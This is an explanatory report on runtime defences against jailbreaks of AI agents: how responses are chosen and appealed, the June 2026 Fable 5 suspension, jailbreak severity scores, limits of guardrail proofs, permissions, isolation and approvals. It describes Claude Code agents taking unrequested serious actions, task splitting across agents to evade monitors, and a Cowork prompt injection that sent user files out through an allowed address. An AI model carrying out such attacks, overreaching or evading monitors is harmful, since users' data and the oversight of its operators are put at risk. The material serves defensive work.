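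The more disruptive a response is, the fewer false flags an operator can accept. If a warning wastes one minute, staff lose a little over three hours to 200 false flags a day. If each flag instead led to a suspension that took four hours to lift, the total would be 800 hours, and even 10 false flags a day would waste 40 hours. An operator can therefore use a low threshold for warnings and a much higher one for suspensions, even with the same detector.

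Rerouting is fairly mild because the user still gets an answer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that rerouting would happen in under 5% of sessions. Rerouting helps when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill, as with writing exploits. It does much less to stop an agent from exporting a customer table, because a weaker model with the same database client can copy the table just as well. Pausing the database client would be more effective. Forrester also notes that Anthropic's customers don't control the safeguard's scope or sensitivity, so an operator should test whether its agent can finish a task if the model changes partway through.

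Stopping a session can also cause damage. If the agent is moving records between two databases, an abrupt stop may leave some records in both and others in neither. The software should finish or reverse the current operation before it ends the session, unless that operation is the harmful one.

### Which responses must be automatic

Human review is too slow to stop many agent actions. If a reviewer opens an alert immediately and takes six minutes to read it, an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds will meanwhile make 72 calls. Software therefore has to block a dangerous call before it runs, stop a harmful answer while the model is writing it, and reroute a request before the model responds. Kumari's *Explained* describes probes that OpenAI is developing to interrupt harmful responses and block tool calls.

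In some cases the software can hold the call until a person decides. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends human approval for sensitive tasks. This makes sense for deleting a table, where a few minutes' delay usually does little harm. It works less well for a job that runs at night when nobody is on call, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens if no one answers. Refusing the call is the safer default for an irreversible action. A person's approval isn't always reliable, either. In the flagged Claude Code sessions described earlier, serious actions that the user hadn't requested were more common where users approved actions by hand than where a classifier approved them.

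Lasting suspensions, disciplinary action and police reports can almost always wait for a person to decide. Stolen credentials are the main exception, because a thief may open new sessions faster than anyone can close them. In that case the software could suspend the account for an hour and alert someone, who can then extend the suspension or let it expire. The time limit keeps an innocent employee from being locked out for a weekend if nobody reads the alert.

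### Appeals

Some users will lose access because of a false flag or a reviewer's mistake. Suppose Ines works late from a hotel during an authorised test, and the company suspends her account because the device and the hour are unusual. Her test ends on Friday, so if an appeal takes three days, she may not regain access in time to finish, even if the appeal succeeds.

The notice Ines receives should identify the action that led to the suspension, the rule involved and the person to contact. It shouldn't give the detector's score or the exact phrase that triggered it, since a real attacker could use them to adjust the next attempt. The company could confirm in a few minutes that Ines is using the account by calling a number already in the staff directory. During the appeal, it could restore her access to low-risk tools and leave the shell paused.

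Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, with access to the original log as well as the first reviewer's summary. If the appeal succeeds, the company also has to correct the label on Ines's session. Otherwise it could enter the training data as an attack and make similar false flags more likely.

The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of the false-positive rate, because few people will appeal a warning and a guilty user may well appeal a suspension. Appeals can still reveal a pattern. If five of this month's seven successful appeals came from the security team, the detector probably has no record of some of that team's authorisations.

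An operator may also have to appeal to its model provider, which can suspend the operator's whole account and cut off every employee's access to the agent. The operator should know whom to contact and, for essential work, may want an agreement with a second provider.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

Other people may be able to repeat a successful jailbreak, so the response has to deal with the technique as well as the user. In June 2026, one reported technique led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for every customer.

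Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that the US government learned of the researchers' report and, on 12 June, applied export controls to both models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

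The order seems to have followed a disagreement about how serious the bypass was. According to *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article in Компьютерное Обозрение based on Politico's reporting, officials had demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the flaws were limited and posed no real threat, and that complete immunity to such attacks is impossible. The Commerce Department then imposed the controls.

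The government's published reasons are brief. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither explanation, as Bove reports it, identifies what this technique would have let an attacker do that was otherwise impossible.

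Anthropic argues that an attacker would have gained nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of the single exploit. If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those results from attackers.

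This is fairly strong evidence about the reported results, although it comes from the company whose product was under restriction. Anthropic doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, and a model can find a flaw more easily if someone points it at the right code. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. A government could accept all the test results and still worry that the same technique, or a variation on it, would work on something more dangerous. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

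Outside opinion was mixed. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the US response outsized, though Techzine admits it knew few of the specifics. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" but argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. Both positions are reasonable, because a narrow technique can still produce one very harmful result. The dispute over Fable 5 is about whether this technique produced such a result, and outsiders would need the Amazon report to settle it.

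The government let a group of more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had developed with the government. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Strong safeguards can still have a narrow gap, so the existence of a jailbreak alone is a poor basis for suspending a model.

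### The safety margin

Anthropic describes the Amazon technique as a borderline case because, in its view, the technique reached only requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. It calls these requests the safety margin.

Suppose every request has a true risk between 0 and 100, and the provider wants to block everything at 60 or above. The classifier can only estimate the risk, so the provider sets the threshold at 40, which leaves a margin of 20 points. If a user disguises requests so that they score 15 points lower, a request with a true risk of 50 scores 35 and gets through. The jailbreak has worked, but the request's true risk is below 60, so it isn't one the provider most wanted to block. A request with a true risk of 70 scores 55, and the classifier still blocks it. The user would need to lower its score by more than 30 points to get it through.

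A wider margin gives more protection but also blocks more requests from honest users. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 would stop the request that looked like a 35, but also every undisguised request between 30 and 40. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users. No margin protects against a disguise that makes every request look harmless.

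Anthropic uses this picture to distinguish universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak reaches requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. When it restored access, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

In a later post, Anthropic sorts cyber-security requests into four groups and describes how the classifiers should treat each.

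| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin causes some false positives |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges | Block until better controls can limit access to trusted users |
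| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data out | Block |

Penetration tests are in the high-risk group even when the system's owner has approved them. If the invented company's agent ran on Fable 5, the provider's classifier could therefore block some of Ines's work even though the company's own record permits it. The company couldn't fix this by changing its own threshold.

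### Retraining after a bypass

Anthropic says the retrained classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tests or say how much they varied.

The number of tests matters because the claimed miss rate is so low. If a classifier really missed 1% of attempts, it would still catch all 300 of 300 independent tests about 5% of the time:

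0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A developer needs roughly 300 independent tests without a miss to be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%. Slightly reworded copies of one prompt don't count as independent.

The new classifier blocks a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, gave attackers nothing new, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which Anthropic lists as benign. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Users had already complained that the first version of Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. If developers at the invented company sent the agent 10,000 coding requests a day, a rise of half a percentage point would mean 50 more wrong refusals or reroutes every day.

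Too many wrong refusals can also lead honest users to attempt jailbreaks. Forrester predicted that the first document most security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for getting around its restrictions. If a detector shows a surge of attempts after a provider tightens a classifier, the operator should check whether they come from its own staff trying to do permitted work.

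A team that retrains its own detector after a bypass can limit these side effects by including harmless requests that resemble the attack in the training data. For the Amazon technique, these would include ordinary requests to find and fix bugs. Without them, the detector may learn to treat the whole subject as suspicious. The team should keep some variations of the attack out of the training data for the final test and, given what happened in the MTK experiments, retest the detector on every older attack family. Running the new version on live traffic without letting it block anything would show how many more ordinary requests it flags.

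The team should then run the new detector on its stored sessions to check whether anyone used the technique before the fix. Any matches go into the same queue as other alerts, but with high priority, because these attempts may have succeeded. An operator that relies on a provider's model usually can't retrain the provider's classifier, but it can search its own logs, pause the affected tool and report the technique. Anthropic opened a programme for such reports about Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws, and said a new team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

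### Four criteria for severity

Компьютерное Обозрение reports that during the dispute over Fable 5, the government and Anthropic agreed that officials had no clear way to assess such an incident. Anthropic proposed a severity score and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

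The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
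- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The draft bases capability gain on expertise in cyber-security, and ease of weaponisation on expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a skilled prompter several hours but produces something even an expert attacker couldn't have written would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable results reduce the capability gain, because the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell which ones work.

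The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, for example, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

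Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's score depends on timing. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The same rule would probably give the Amazon technique a CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. That may be correct, but Anthropic drafted the rule after losing access to its own market over this case, so outsiders should be able to check the tests behind a score.

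### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but found no confirmation that one led to the other. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

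To see how the scoring works, suppose a tester at the invented company finds a jailbreak that makes the agent write working exploits for three common types of web application flaw. Free tools can exploit simple cases of these flaws, but the agent also writes exploits for some that would take a specialist a day. The technique needs about five tries and some experience with language models. It isn't public, but the tester found it in an afternoon without special access.

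| Criterion | What 0 and 3 mean | Invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: no better than existing tools or models. 3: similar to the model without safeguards | Saves a specialist time, but doesn't unlock everything | 2 |
| Capability scope | 0: one specific action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack | Three types of flaw, all within exploit writing | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 0: an expert has to steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort | Several tries and some experience | 1 |
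| Ease of discovery | 0: needs great expense, special access or infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up | Unpublished, but not hard to find | 2 |

The total is 7 out of 12. Tom's Hardware describes only the ends of each scale, so the middle scores require judgement. If each score could reasonably be one point higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 11. Two companies that want comparable scores would therefore need to practise on the same examples first.

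The score can also change after the first assessment. If someone published the technique, ease of discovery would rise to 3 and the total to 8. If a free tool that did the same work appeared, the capability gain would drop to 0 and the other scores would no longer matter much.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as an existing tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. If existing tools include everything an attacker can get from a poorly protected model, one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity score of a jailbreak against another developer's model. The lower score accurately reflects what an attacker gains, but it might give the second developer less reason to fix the jailbreak, which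 would matter again if the first developer improved its safeguards.

An older score from 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, treats other models quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models it affects. The other two variables measure how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous its results are. If the tester's technique affected two of five vendors and four of ten models, with values of 0.5 for flexibility and 0.8 for danger, it would score 5.5. If it affected all the vendors and models, it would score 7.9. Under the Forum's framework, finding that the technique works on every vendor's models could lower the score, because an attacker could get similar results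 from another developer's model. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many developers to warn, and the Forum's is more useful for judging how much one developer's failure adds to the danger.

Neither is enough for an operator. A jailbreak that gets the invented company's agent to export its customer table gives an attacker no new cyber-security skill, so its capability gain is probably 0, but it could still be the company's worst incident of the year. The Forum stresses that a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and leaves such cases to ordinary security practices. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, instead of by the technique alone. After the export, the company would need to know how many records left its network, whether the recipient can still open them, and how many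 other employees have an agent with the same permissions.

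## Why runtime filtering is not enough, and what covers the gaps

Runtime filters make mistakes, so an operator has to decide how to divide effort between making them more accurate and limiting the harm from what they miss. Several researchers have tried to prove that a perfect filter is impossible. Their proofs have less bearing on real filters than the papers' titles suggest, though one shows where software can enforce a rule exactly. The practical gaps are a stronger reason to add other measures, because some would remain even if the filter judged every exchange correctly.

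### Vassilev's proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The paper appeared first as a preprint, then in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

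Vassilev assumes that an AI system makes every decision by computation, that prompts can have any length, and that computing power is unlimited. He also argues that any policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding an irrelevant sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. He models a guardrail as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof shows the statement is true.

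The proof uses a fixed number *n* and the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Only the number *n* changes the program's length, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This contradiction means the checker cannot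 verify the statement for any prompt.

But this unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, while a filter needs to know whether the prompt is forbidden. Vassilev asserts without argument that some prompts will therefore evade any policy. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "export" is a counterexample. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but a text search catches all of them. It would be a poor policy, since users could ask for the same thing in other words, but the proof doesn't address how well a rule captures its author's intention. As written, the proof's search program also has to list all the forbidden prompts up to each length, which requires a perfect way of recognising them.

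Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. One of its two cases is that short programs can output every forbidden prompt. The statement is then false, so no checker verifies it, and the theorem holds but implies nothing about filters. When length is limited, a complete list of the forbidden prompts exists in principle and would be a perfect filter. Nobody could compile it, because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^100 prompts. Vassilev also makes this point, which is a better reason than the theorem to expect testing to miss something.

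Even if the conclusion is right, the proof doesn't show how much work it takes to find a prompt that defeats the guardrails. It would hold whether the search took five minutes or a thousand years. Vassilev acknowledges that he gives attackers no recipe, and in the announcement he says the aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. He also gives good advice that doesn't depend on the proof, recommending constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the impact of a successful attack and recover quickly.

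### Other proofs and their assumptions

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM Censorship*, but they start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. So if a policy forbids programs because of what they do, no filter can judge all programs correctly. They admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

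Their next result does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and that the user can undo the disguise but the filter can't. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or block everything. The result applies only to filters that read the output alone. The user has to request the disguise somewhere, so a filter that reads the prompt and response together, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may detect the request. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result doesn't cover such combined methods, and they didn't consider probes.

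*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that it is possible to build time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing.

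The assumption about speed is realistic, since the first stage of a cascade is useful because it runs much faster than the model. Other assumptions are more restrictive. The result assumes that the filter can't read the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to probes. The vulnerable model is also constructed for the proof, and the paper concedes that its behaviour may be contrived. The paper proves a separate result for output filters, which holds even when the filter runs longer than the model, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise in the output, and a copy of the customer table is easy to recognise.

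Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. The flaw seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason to take such results seriously, though one case can't show how often theoretical weaknesses are exploited.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the most careful account of what these proofs establish. It defines a filter as exact if it blocks every forbidden output and nothing else. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. Otherwise, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs.

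A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely err in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate. The filter passes the permitted texts from a finite set that accounts for nearly all traffic and blocks everything else. For some policies, however, no general method can build these filters. A low average error rate also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose the inputs on which the filter fails.

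Two other preprints from November 2026 support the same conclusion. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, such obstacles were "adversarial rather than typical". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) finds that limits on an agent's context and running time make its safety decidable in principle. But the problem is still PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves large cases in a practical amount of time.

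Amer and colleagues prove the most useful result for someone who runs an agent. No filter can read an arbitrary program and always determine whether it will take a harmful action, but software that watches the program run can stop it just before that action, without error. This requires a list of the harmful actions and software that can see and stop every action. For example, the invented company can't tell from a request whether its agent will eventually try to delete a table, but its database can refuse every delete command.

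This doesn't work when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. Software then has to judge the text before the user receives it, which brings back the original problem. Some defences therefore work against an agent's harmful actions but not against harmful answers.

### Harmless parts and narrow permissions

A filter can judge every request correctly and still miss a harmful plan. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that if each part of a divided task is harmless, the user doesn't need a jailbreak. In its tests, dividing the task increased misuse modestly on cyber-security questions and more on biology questions. *Magnet* (2026) gives each part to a new assistant that shares no conversation history with the others, so the complete plan never appears in any one agent's context. Using several agents doesn't solve the problem,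 because agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together, as Franco and Gershenson prove.

Connecting a user's sessions helps, but a monitor also has to recognise the harmful goal that the separate requests serve. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that nobody can list every harmful goal for a monitor in advance. It also observes that an agent working through a divided task typically causes smaller harms, such as accessing credentials or scraping data, several requests before the final one. Permissions can block these earlier steps even if no one knows the goal.

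Narrow permissions give an agent only the access its current task requires. The invented company's agent mostly resolves tickets, so its database login could be limited to customers with an open ticket and to 50 records per session. The employee who asked which tables held email addresses could still get an answer. She then asked for all the addresses, and later for a file. With these limits, the request for all the addresses would fail however innocent each message looked, because the database wouldn't return them all.

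The limit also has to cover periods longer than one session. If the only limit were 50 records per session, she could collect 2,000 records in 40 sessions. A daily limit closes that gap if the software counts each user's records across all sessions.

The agent's permissions should also depend on who is using it. If it connects to every system through one powerful account, an accountant can use it to get data that her own login wouldn't let her see. The database should allow only what both the agent and the employee are permitted to do.

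Some legitimate work, such as sending an annual letter to every customer, needs broad access. Running it as a separate job with its own approval is safer than raising the limit for all 20,000 daily sessions. Permissions also can't stop someone from collecting individually harmless answers and combining them outside the company. Only the provider or operator can detect this, by connecting the requests.

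### Identical requests and verified access

When Ines and Paul send the same request for a port scan, the company has to check its records to tell them apart. Verified access means confirming who someone is and what they are allowed to do before giving them a sensitive capability.

*Asymmetry by Design* sketches how a model provider could do this with three levels of access. The top level is for organisations that many others depend on, such as makers of operating systems and security products. They would get the full model with minimal safeguards, because they can use it well, protect it from theft and prevent a lot of damage. Other trusted defenders, including some smaller ones, would get partial access with reduced safeguards. Everyone else would get a model whose safeguards cover skills useful for both attack and defence. The invented company would probably be at the lowest level, or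 the middle one at best.

Within the company, the operator can make the check more specific. When the owner of the billing network approves Ines's test, the software could issue a temporary credential that names her, lists the permitted addresses and expires on Friday. The scanning tool would not run without it, so Paul's request would fail even if the agent accepted his claim of authorisation. The company could also loosen the filter for Ines while her credential is valid, so that it wrongly flags her work less often.

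This makes the credential worth stealing. A short expiry time and a physical security key at login reduce the risk, and restricting the credential to the billing network limits what a thief could do with it. Verified access can't prevent Ines from misusing a permitted scan, but it leaves a clear record that she ran it.

### Misuse without a jailbreak

A more accurate jailbreak filter wouldn't have stopped the employee who was leaving for a competitor, because no rule forbade the export. The user may not even have bad intentions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher on an internal red team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it to send login credentials outside the company. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect, because the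 request came from the logged-in user.

This case resembles a prompt injection because someone other than the user wrote the instruction, but the instruction arrived in the user's message. Anthropic's post gives several other rates, and each measures something different.

| Rate | What Anthropic counted | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% on one try, 5–6% after 100 adaptive tries | Successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark | Prompt injection |
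| About 17% | Overeager actions that Claude Code's classifier missed | Agent overreach |
| 24 of 25 | Runs in which the attacker's prompt worked | An attacker's instruction passed on by the user |
| About 93% | Permission requests that users approved | Human oversight |

None of these figures is a jailbreak rate. The 0.1% is weak evidence about an employee who pressures the agent to break a company rule, because a model can be trained to ignore instructions in a web page but still has to follow most instructions from its user. The 24 failures in 25 runs came from one prompt written to succeed, so they don't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

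### Isolation

Isolation means running the agent in an environment from which it can reach only certain files, machines and network addresses. This limits the damage from a harmful action, whether a user, an outsider or the agent itself caused it. Attackers who adapt to a filter can get past it more often than its test results suggest, and this is true of every filter, but they can't unblock a network address by rewording a request.

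Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, in a sandbox that lets it read files but write only in the project's folder, and that blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user has shared.

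The choice depends partly on whether users can judge if a command is dangerous. Most Claude Code users are developers, who often can. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to do this, so it gives them a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. The invented company's support staff are like Cowork's users, so asking them to approve shell commands would protect very little.

Isolation works best if the agent never holds anything worth stealing. Cowork keeps login credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. The company could similarly have software outside the container add the database password to each permitted query, so that a jailbroken agent would have no password to reveal.

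In its post on Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic claims that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". An incident with Cowork suggests that this is too strong as a general claim. An outside researcher showed that a planted instruction could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker through a network address it was allowed to use. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything anyone can do there. For example, if the invented company lets its agent reach a public storage service, the agent can also reach an attacker's account on that service. The boundary has to specify the company's own account, as Anthropic's has done since the fix.

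Anthropic had built the component that failed itself, while the established isolation software held. An operator should therefore use standard tools where it can and test its own additions most thoroughly. It should also apply the isolation boundary before the agent's software reads anything. Three reported flaws in Claude Code involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project.

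Isolation can also hide evidence. Business customers' security software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though this doesn't replace live monitoring. An operator that deletes each container when a session ends has to copy the logs out first, or investigators may be unable to reconstruct the session behind an alert.

The invented company can't isolate its agent completely, because the agent works with real customer records and servers. To protect them, the company has to rely on permissions and on checks before the most damaging actions.

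### Approval before harm, and recovery after it

Many actions finish before anyone reads an alert, so the software can require a person's approval before any action that can't be undone. This works only if the requests are rare. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. After Anthropic introduced the sandbox, Claude Code could do more without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

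The invented company has about 1,000 sessions a day in which the agent exports data, deletes something or changes permissions. If each needed a one-minute approval, the work would take nearly 17 hours a day, and people would soon stop reading the requests. If only large exports and permanent deletions needed approval, there might be 20 requests a day, and an approver could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. For an export, the request should show which table the agent would copy, how many records it contains and where they would go. The software should take these facts from the proposed command, because a jailbroken agent might describe it misleadingly.

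The most serious actions may need approval from two authorised people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a NIST control for this, called dual authorisation. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns that requiring two approvals can be risky when an immediate response is needed. A company could require two approvals to export the customer table but let one person on call shut the agent down.

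An approval rule also needs to be backed by a stricter control. Claude Code asks before running a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, even if another rule would allow the command. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that this "is a permission gate, not a sandbox". The gate works only if Claude Code recognises the command, whereas denying write access in the file system protects the folder however the command is written.

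Some actions don't need approval if the company makes them reversible. For example, the database could keep deleted records for 30 days, and the mail system could hold messages for ten minutes before sending them. But the company can't undo a leak. It can only revoke stolen passwords and tell the people affected. It therefore makes sense to use approvals mainly for disclosures and recovery mainly for deletions and other changes.

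Suppose a jailbroken agent corrupts some customer records at noon and a reviewer discovers it at six. Restoring the whole database from the noon backup would also erase six hours of everyone else's work, or about 5,000 sessions. If the log ties each change to a session, the company can reverse only the harmful session's changes. The agent's login must not be able to alter the backups or the log, and the company should practise a recovery before it needs one.

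Recovery also shouldn't depend on the agent. Willison (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code's classifier allowed a malicious process to start and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. Whoever is on call should be able to stop the container, revoke its token and disconnect it from the network without going through the agent or its filter. Willison concludes that anyone whose agent might attract attackers should run it in a sandbox with limited network access and no cloud credentials.

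### What filters still contribute

Filters are still necessary. For harmful text, such as weapons instructions, there may be no tool call for a permission to block, so the main defenses are the filter and the model's own refusals. A good filter can work well there. Constitutional Classifiers++ reports one high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 red-team attempts.

Filters also slow attacks. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and each try is independent, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to get one past it. At ten minutes per try, that is over three hours of work. Halving the miss rate doubles the average to 40 tries, or nearly seven hours. Some people will give up, particularly employees who only wanted to avoid an inconvenient rule. The delay matters less to a well-funded group, which can automate its attempts.

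Blocked attempts also give an operator evidence that can help them stop an account before a later attempt succeeds. A permission system records its refusals too, but a failed database query looks much the same whether it came from a jailbreak or a typo. The filter's flag points to the conversation behind the query, where a reviewer can see what the user was trying to do. If the model refuses an attempt before it reaches a tool, only a detector will flag it.

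### Comparing the losses

The invented company has about 300 jailbreak attempts a month. Suppose its filter misses 5% of them, each missed attempt succeeds, and each success costs $10,000. The expected loss is

300 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $150,000 a month

A filter that misses only 2.5% would reduce this to $75,000. Permissions that cap each loss at $200 would reduce it to $3,000, even with the original filter. If a leaked customer record costs the company $4, the 50-record limit caps each loss at $200, as long as the user can't get around it by opening more sessions.

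Amer and colleagues give the same calculation for a single use of a model. The expected loss is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that output causes. With 600,000 sessions a month, α is 0.0005 and the minimum expected loss is 25 cents per session, which again adds up to $150,000 a month. A filter reduces σ and permissions reduce λ, and because the formula multiplies them, the two reductions compound.

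| | Loss of $10,000 per success | Loss capped at $200 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, and every attempt succeeds | $3,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Filter misses 5% | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| Filter misses 2.5% | $75,000 | $1,500 |

The top row is a worst case, because the model would refuse some attempts by itself. Even so, a company with good permissions has reason to keep its filter, which saves $57,000 a month in this example. Once the cap is in place, halving the misses again saves only $1,500.

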